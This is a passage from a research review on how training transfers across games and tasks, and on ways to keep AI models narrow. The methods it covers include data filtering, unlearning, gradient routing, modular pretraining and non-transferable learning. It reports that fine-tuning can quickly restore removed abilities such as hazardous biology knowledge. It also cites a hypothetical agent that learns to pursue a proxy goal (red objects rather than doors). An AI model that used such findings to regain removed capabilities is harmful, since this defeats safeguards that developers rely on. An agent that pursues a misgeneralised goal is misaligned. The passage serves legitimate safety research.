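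Momentè and colleagues also measured how much the weight changes from training on different roles overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.41 for roles from the same game, 0.24 for roles from different games and about 0.0015 for random changes. But overlap did not reliably predict transfer. It was fairly high both for the two Taboo roles, which harmed each other, and for another pair that helped each other. Overlap is also the same in both directions, so it can't explain why transfer often goes only one way.

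Each role had only 20 test games, so a few results could change a score a lot. The map of relationships between games leaves out cases where training made the model worse, so it is better evidence about which games can help than about whether training helps more than it harms overall.

### Commercial video games

Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) describes an agent that sees the screen and uses a keyboard and mouse. Its developers fine-tuned a Gemini model on recorded play from seven commercial games and three research environments, and mixed in some of Gemini's ordinary training data to preserve its other abilities. They tested it on ASKA, a Viking survival game, and on 50 Minecraft tasks, neither of which was in the gameplay training.

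The two held-out games test somewhat different things because Gemini, the base model, probably knew much more about Minecraft than about ASKA before SIMA 2's training. Text and pictures about Minecraft are common online, whereas ASKA only became available to players in June 2024. But ASKA still involves familiar activities such as gathering wood, crafting and fighting.

The SIMA 2 paper reports a large improvement over SIMA 1 and good generalisation to unseen environments. Comparing the two agents is a weak test of transfer, because SIMA 2 also has a much more capable base model and can reason about its instructions. A better test would compare the same Gemini model with and without training on other games, and give both versions the same help with the controls.

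NitroGen comes closer to this kind of comparison. It learned from about 40,000 hours of video of more than 1,000 games, without language instructions. The paper reports that, on unseen games, it succeeded up to 52% more often than models trained from scratch. That figure is the best case, not the average, and it is relative, so it would raise a 40% success rate to about 61%.

Success in a new game doesn't measure transfer without a baseline. *GameWAM* (2026) reports that an agent trained on Minecraft chopped trees in 85% of attempts but killed cows in only 10% when placed in VoxeLibre, a similar game, without further training. *GameWAM* presents this as a diagnostic test and doesn't claim that the agent would transfer to very different games.

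### When broader training helps

More varied training helps most when the new task resembles some of the training tasks. Luo and colleagues describe a study of 120 training configurations that varied the amount of data, the number of game worlds and the size of the model. More data improved performance in the training worlds, while training on more varied worlds improved transfer to related worlds but had little effect on transfer to very different ones.

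For a fixed amount of data, training on more games can also help more than training on more recordings of each game. In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, training on two recordings from each of 20 games led to 34.0% exact predictions after practice on the new games, compared with 29.2% for a similar amount of data from only four games. But accuracy on cells that changed, a less strict measure, stopped improving after eight training games, so adding more may have limited benefit.

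*Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (2026) illustrates how much task variety transfer can require. In a continuous control problem, increasing the number of training variations from 1 to 1,000 reduced the transfer gap on a second set of tasks from about 0.95 to 0.5. Learning the second set also stopped harming performance on the first. According to the title, however, diversity also made continual learning harder.

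Agents generalise more easily when the rules stay the same. *Witness* (2026) reports that gains from training on puzzle games with fixed levels carried over to unseen layouts with the same rules, so its developers concentrated on adding new rules. Similarly, when Xi and colleagues trained the larger model on easy WebShop tasks, its score on hard WebShop tasks rose by 60 points, far more than any gain they found between environments.

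The following averages come from the studies by Meng and Xi and their colleagues:

| Experiment | Gain in training domain | Gain elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | 6.7 | 3.8 |
| Small visual games | 42.8 | 12.2 |
| Text environments, smaller model | 50.7 | 3.3 |
| Text environments, larger model | 41.5 | 3.4 |

The puzzles show the smallest difference partly because Meng and colleagues used new environments to measure even the gains within a category, while the other experiments trained and tested on the same game or environment. The models were also fairly small and their extra training was narrow, so these results may understate what very broad training can do for a leading model.

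Even with several training games, transfer can stop at simple tasks. In an experiment by Luo and colleagues, a small model learned from expert programs for two or three browser games. It then completed the first task in 26 of 30 runs in one new game and 24 of 30 in another, while other methods managed at most 19 and 12. No method completed the second task in either game, but that task took more than the 100 steps allowed. The model made far more progress towards the goal than the other methods in one game and slightly less in the other.

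### Perception, knowledge or a way of solving problems

Much of the transfer seems to come from learning to use the interface. In the study of 120 configurations, training at first improved performance broadly across worlds, which the researchers attribute to learning the interface. Later gains came from learning about particular worlds and extended only to similar ones. Learning the interface would also explain why training on any other Gym-V game greatly raised the model's score on FrozenLake, which was almost zero before training.

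An agent might learn a good general method and still fail a new visual task because it can't read the picture. Meng and colleagues trained a model to find the longest path in a picture, and it made little progress from the image alone. When they added a written description of the picture, it quickly approached the best possible score.

An agent can learn what to aim for from broad pretraining without learning the necessary movements. An agent trained on text about Minecraft may have learned that making a pickaxe requires wood, but it still has to recognise a tree, walk to it and hold down the correct button. SIMA 2 combines broad pretraining with training in how to act, so we can't tell from its success in new games how much each contributes.

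There is less evidence that training on one task teaches a general way of solving problems. The best example in these studies is that training on SearchQA improved performance on WebShop, but the method that carried over was specific to search. In Gym-V, training on Minesweeper improved FrozenLake more than training on Sokoban did, and training on FrozenLake improved Minesweeper more than training on Sokoban did. We might expect Sokoban to have helped more than the other games if it had taught the model to plan generally. This is only weak evidence that it didn't, since these games may not need the same kind of lookahead.

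Training on some tasks can improve an agent's ability to adapt to others, as it did for the world models that practised on more games and for AdA, which learned to explore new tasks in its simulated world. An agent trained this way may do badly on a new task at first and still learn it faster than an agent without the earlier training, so a test that ends before the agent has practised won't measure the benefit.

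Luo and colleagues suggest changing one part of a game at a time. Researchers could alter its appearance but keep the rules, rearrange the controls but keep the task, or change the legal actions but keep the scene. If an agent copes with new colours and controls but fails when the rules change, its earlier training probably taught it to see and control the game but not to work out new rules.

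## What it costs to keep a learner narrow

A developer may want a system that is good at chosen tasks and not much else. A narrow model can be cheaper to run and easier to check, and it may lack abilities that people could misuse. But Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) point out in *On the creation of narrow AI* that the best AI system in almost any field today is a general one. Keeping a system narrow therefore usually takes more compute or data, or makes the system perform worse.

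### Specialists or an adapted generalist

Suppose that training one specialist from scratch costs S units of compute, training a generalist costs G, and adapting the generalist to a task costs A. For N tasks, separate specialists cost N·S and the generalist costs G + N·A. The generalist is cheaper once

N > G / (S − A).

A depends mostly on how much the tasks have in common. If broad training has already taught the model most of what a task requires, adaptation costs little. If the tasks share almost nothing, adaptation costs nearly as much as starting again. The table uses the same illustrative figures as the earlier foundation-model example, with S at 50 and G at 1,000, and varies only A:

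| Shared structure | A | Generalist is cheaper from | 100 specialists | Generalist and 100 adaptations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly everything | 1 | 21 tasks | 5,000 | 1,100 |
| About half | 25 | 41 tasks | 5,000 | 3,500 |
| Very little | 45 | 201 tasks | 5,000 | 5,500 |

These totals leave out the cost of making the adapted models narrow. A generalist adapted to process invoices probably keeps most of its other abilities, which a specialist trained only on invoices never had. A developer who wants 100 narrow systems may have to pay to adapt 100 copies and to remove the other abilities from each one.

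### Skills that need broader training

The formula also assumes that a specialist can learn its task from that task's data alone. Michaud and colleagues built an artificial task to test this. Each input contains 64 ones and zeros, plus four switches that each select a different group of four digits. With one switch on, the network has to decide whether the selected group contains an odd number of ones. With all four on, it has to decide whether the 16 selected digits together contain an odd number of ones.

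Forty networks trained on a mixture of the four simple tasks and the combined one, and another 40 trained on the combined task alone. Within 2 billion examples, 27 of the networks trained on the mixture learned the combined task, although it made up only a fifth of their training. None of the networks trained only on the combined task learned it.

The combined task is hard to learn directly because a partial solution doesn't help. Even if a network knows whether 15 of the 16 relevant digits contain an odd number of ones, the last digit can reverse the answer. There are about 490 trillion ways to choose 16 digits out of 64, but only 635,376 ways to choose four. A network that has learned the simple tasks can reuse its four answers and only has to learn how to combine them.

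Michaud and colleagues call this task fairly contrived, and note that a self-driving car doesn't need to train on a broad collection of text. But the same problem may arise in language. *Exclusive Unlearning* (2026) describes a method for making a model forget everything except one domain. A network trained instead from random weights on the data for that domain scored nearly 0% because it never learned basic language. That data was meant for adjusting a trained model, so there may have been too little of it.

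### Cutting a small model out of a large one

If a skill needs broad training, a developer can train a general model and then cut it down. Michaud and colleagues cut down Llama-3.2-1B, a small open language model, by deleting parts of it and retraining the rest on Python code. Reaching a given accuracy at a given size took much less data this way than training a new model or distilling one (teaching a small model to copy a larger one's predictions). The comparison does not count the training of the original general model.

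Pruning doesn't always remove unwanted skills. Michaud and colleagues took small networks that had learned two combined tasks and deleted the neurons that mattered least for one of them. In some of these networks, a little retraining brought back some of the skill at the other task. How much the skills overlapped depended on each network's random initial weights. Further training on the wanted task, with a penalty that pushed whole neurons towards zero, separated the skills, and the unwanted one did not come back.

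The language model had no obvious set of Python neurons. After enough retraining, deleting parts at random worked about as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), by contrast, reports that some other abilities depended on a few attention heads, the parts of a transformer that pass information between tokens, and that disabling those heads removed the ability. Developers can probably cut out some skills more cleanly than others.

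Michaud and colleagues tested their pruned models only on Python. Their experiment therefore shows what it takes to make a small Python model, but not whether that model is narrow.

They also link the difficulty of keeping a model narrow to what makes a model general. If a model is general because it has learned many task-specific circuits, a developer should be able to copy the relevant ones into a smaller network. If it is general because of a single algorithm, a narrow system that performs as well may be much harder to make. On this reasoning, supporters of stored heuristics should expect narrowing to be fairly easy, while people who expect networks to learn general-purpose search should expect it to be hard.

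### Leaving a subject out of the data

Developers can also train a broad model but withhold one subject. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered out biology text that might help someone make a biological weapon, then trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. They measured the effect with questions on related but less dangerous knowledge.

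A list of keywords cleared more than 90% of the documents, and a small classifier could then check the rest. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute used for training, including 0.83% for the classifier. The strictest filter skipped the classifier and discarded every document the keywords had flagged, which was 8.42% of the main training set. The researchers repeated some of the remaining text to replace the lost tokens, and found no loss of unrelated abilities on standard tests.

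The filtered models also stayed behind the unfiltered one through up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of later fine-tuning on the missing subject. That is more than ten times as much fine-tuning as the best methods applied after training could withstand, but only about 0.05% of the tokens in the original training. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a large amount, and suggest that finding suitable text may be a bigger obstacle than paying for the compute.

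Filtering whole documents discards harmless text that shares a page with the unwanted subject. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, instead removed individual tokens about medicine. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. With document filtering, the model matched an unfiltered one trained with about 1/30 of the compute. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. It was slightly worse at biology, a related subject, but no worse at other subjects.

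The effect grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to filter the training data of larger models. But missing even a small part of the unwanted data can make the skill much easier to acquire later. *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) describes chess networks whose training left out all or nearly all examples of what to do when in check. Networks trained on 3% of these examples later needed only a quarter as much training to acquire the skill as networks trained on none.

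Filtering may also discard text that would have been useful for something else. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), which examines filtering for quality rather than safety, finds that sufficiently large models can learn from very noisy data. If developers have plenty of compute but are short of text, even a modest filter could reduce general performance more than it would if text were abundant.

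### Removing or confining an ability

Filtering has to happen before training. Unlearning methods adjust a trained model until it stops showing an ability. This takes far less compute, but it mostly hides the ability without erasing it.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, demonstrated this with an idealised case. They took a model that had learned the unwanted material and trained it to match, almost perfectly, the outputs of a model that had never seen it. The trained model still relearned the material much faster than the model it was copying. When a network with random weights was trained to copy the same outputs, it learned the material about as slowly as the model it copied. So two models can behave almost identically but differ greatly in how easily they learn an ability. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine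 unlearning", similarly argues that tests of a model's outputs can't show whether particular training data still influences it.

Copying a model into a new network takes a lot of compute. Lee and colleagues reduced this by partly scrambling the unlearned model's weights, then training it to imitate the unscrambled version. Heavier scrambling made the unlearning more durable but required more retraining. At its strongest, the method was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% of the compute. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

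These results come from small models made to forget Korean but keep English, or to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. When Lee and colleagues tried a weaker version on Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model, its average score on a broad test of academic and professional subjects fell by 4.88%. They suspect they retrained it too little.

Even 60% of a large training run is a lot to repeat for every task. With the table's illustrative figures, each removal would take 600 units, so 100 narrow models would take more than 60,000, compared with 5,000 for separate specialists. This kind of removal makes more sense when one cleaned model can serve many purposes, or when the developer was going to distil the model anyway.

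Another approach is to confine an ability to a known part of the network during training, so the developer can delete it afterwards. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced this idea in *Gradient Routing*. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and reserved a small set of its parameters for biology. Articles labelled as biology could change only these parameters. The model also trained on some other articles with the reserved parameters switched off, so it would still work without them.

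The method needed 5–6% more compute to reach the same general performance as ordinary training. Shilov and colleagues then measured how much biology text each model needed before it caught up with an unfiltered one:

| Method | Tokens to relearn biology |
|---|---|
| Ordinary unlearning after training | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology and related subjects | 92 million |
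| Deleting the reserved parameters | 92 million |

Confinement also works better than filtering when some text is mislabelled. In an experiment on removing Spanish from a bilingual model, 20% of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, was not labelled as Spanish. After the reserved parameters were deleted, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model would be after training on 965,000 tokens of it. Most of what it had learned from the unlabelled Spanish had apparently gone into those parameters. The models were very small, and Shilov and colleagues describe the results as a proof of concept.

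In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) extended confinement to models of up to 5 billion parameters, using removable modules for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Removing a module had nearly the same effect as filtering out its subject before training. One training run can therefore replace several filtered ones, and the developer can leave a module switched on for users who need it. Anthropic, which collaborated on the work, calls it preliminary and hasn't used it in its production models.

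It is easier to prevent a model from learning a skill than to make the skill's removal last. In the chess experiments, networks that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to acquire it as networks that had learned and then lost it. For a skill in writing chemical structures, the figure was 4 to 11 times. Before retraining, both groups of chess networks were equally bad at choosing legal moves, so their performance at that point would not have revealed the difference.

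### Training a model to resist reuse

Non-transferable learning tries to make a model useless outside its authorised domain. Researchers developed it mainly to protect companies' intellectual property. As *Non-transferable Pruning* (2024) explains, training minimises

L_S + R_T,

where L_S is the model's error on the tasks it should do, and R_T is a penalty for being useful in a domain where its owner doesn't want it to work. For example, a company might train a model to read printed invoices while penalising it for reading handwritten letters.

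The company has to know in advance that handwritten letters are the problem. The penalty may not affect the model's ability to read receipts or street signs. The original method also needed labelled examples from the forbidden domain, although *Unsupervised Non-transferable Text Classification* (2022) describes a version that needs no labels. Neither version can forbid every task that someone might think of later.

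It is also unclear how long the restriction lasts. *Non-Transferable Learning* (2021), the original paper, predicts that some existing techniques for adapting a model to a new domain would fail to overcome the restriction. But *Non-transferable Pruning* notes that most studies only test the finished model on the forbidden domain without fine-tuning it first. Since fine-tuning can quickly undo ordinary unlearning, those studies provide little evidence about whether the model could learn the forbidden task.

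*Toward Robust Non-Transferable Learning* (2025), a survey and benchmark, cites ICLGuard, a more ambitious method that aims to control how a model learns from examples in its prompt. This comes closer to limiting learning itself, but it is still meant to authorise some uses and block others.

### Discouraging run-time search

All these methods target particular tasks or subjects. Hubinger and colleagues considered two ways to make a network less likely to learn to search at all. The first is to penalise the time the network takes to compute an answer, which should favour stored heuristics.

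The penalty would be awkward to apply to a standard transformer, which performs the same number of steps per token whatever it is computing. The developer would have to limit the number of layers or loops, or the amount of written reasoning. These limits would also hinder long calculations that involve no search.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that a time penalty can do harm as well as good, because it might change what an agent searches for without stopping the search. In their example, an agent trains in mazes where every door is red. Checking whether something is red may take less computation than checking whether it is a door, so the penalty could favour an agent that plans routes to red objects over one that plans routes to doors.

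The other proposal is to put the search in the program around the network, much as AlphaZero's programmers did. If that program already does most of the useful searching, the network has less to gain from learning to search internally. The system would be no less capable, because it would still search, but the programmers would know where the search happens and could limit it or switch it off.

Hubinger and colleagues proposed both ideas as conjectures and didn't test them. A proper test would train otherwise identical networks with and without each measure, then check their internals for signs of planning. The existing evidence is indirect and not very encouraging. Leela Chess Zero's network learned some look-ahead despite having an external search, though it also trained on that search's results. The Sokoban agents sometimes took extra steps while their plans improved, despite a small penalty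 for each step. That penalty applied to moves rather than computation, and a much larger one might have had a different effect.

Suppressing search would also lower performance on tasks that need it, such as Sokoban. A penalty on search might not lower performance in Blocksworld, where the planning network did better without search.

### Ignorance and the inability to learn

Filtering can remove a model's knowledge of a subject but leave it able to learn from new information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage containing the answer to each biology question, and the models did well, although they had done badly without the passages.

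Most of the figures for filtering and removal measure knowledge of a named subject. Some experiments removed a skill, such as multiplication or getting out of check, but the researchers had to choose the skill in advance and collect examples of it. There is no obvious way to do this for the ability to learn new tasks, which a model probably acquires from nearly all its training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise facts that appear in a small part of the data, and less well for general tendencies such as producing toxic text. If they are right, filtering is unlikely to work well on the ability to learn.

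*Exclusive Unlearning* comes closest to a general restriction, because it specifies what the model should keep and tries to suppress the rest. But the paper concludes that harmful abilities remain in the weights, and it recommends the method only where nobody will fine-tune the model afterwards. The method also makes the model worse at harmless tasks outside the chosen domain, which is acceptable in a specialist but not in a general assistant.

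Researchers could test whether a learner is narrow by giving it and an ordinary model the same unfamiliar tasks, with the same number of examples and the same chance to practise. A model that only lacks knowledge should do badly at first and then improve about as quickly as the ordinary one. A narrow learner should keep doing badly on the new tasks while still doing well on the ones it was built for.
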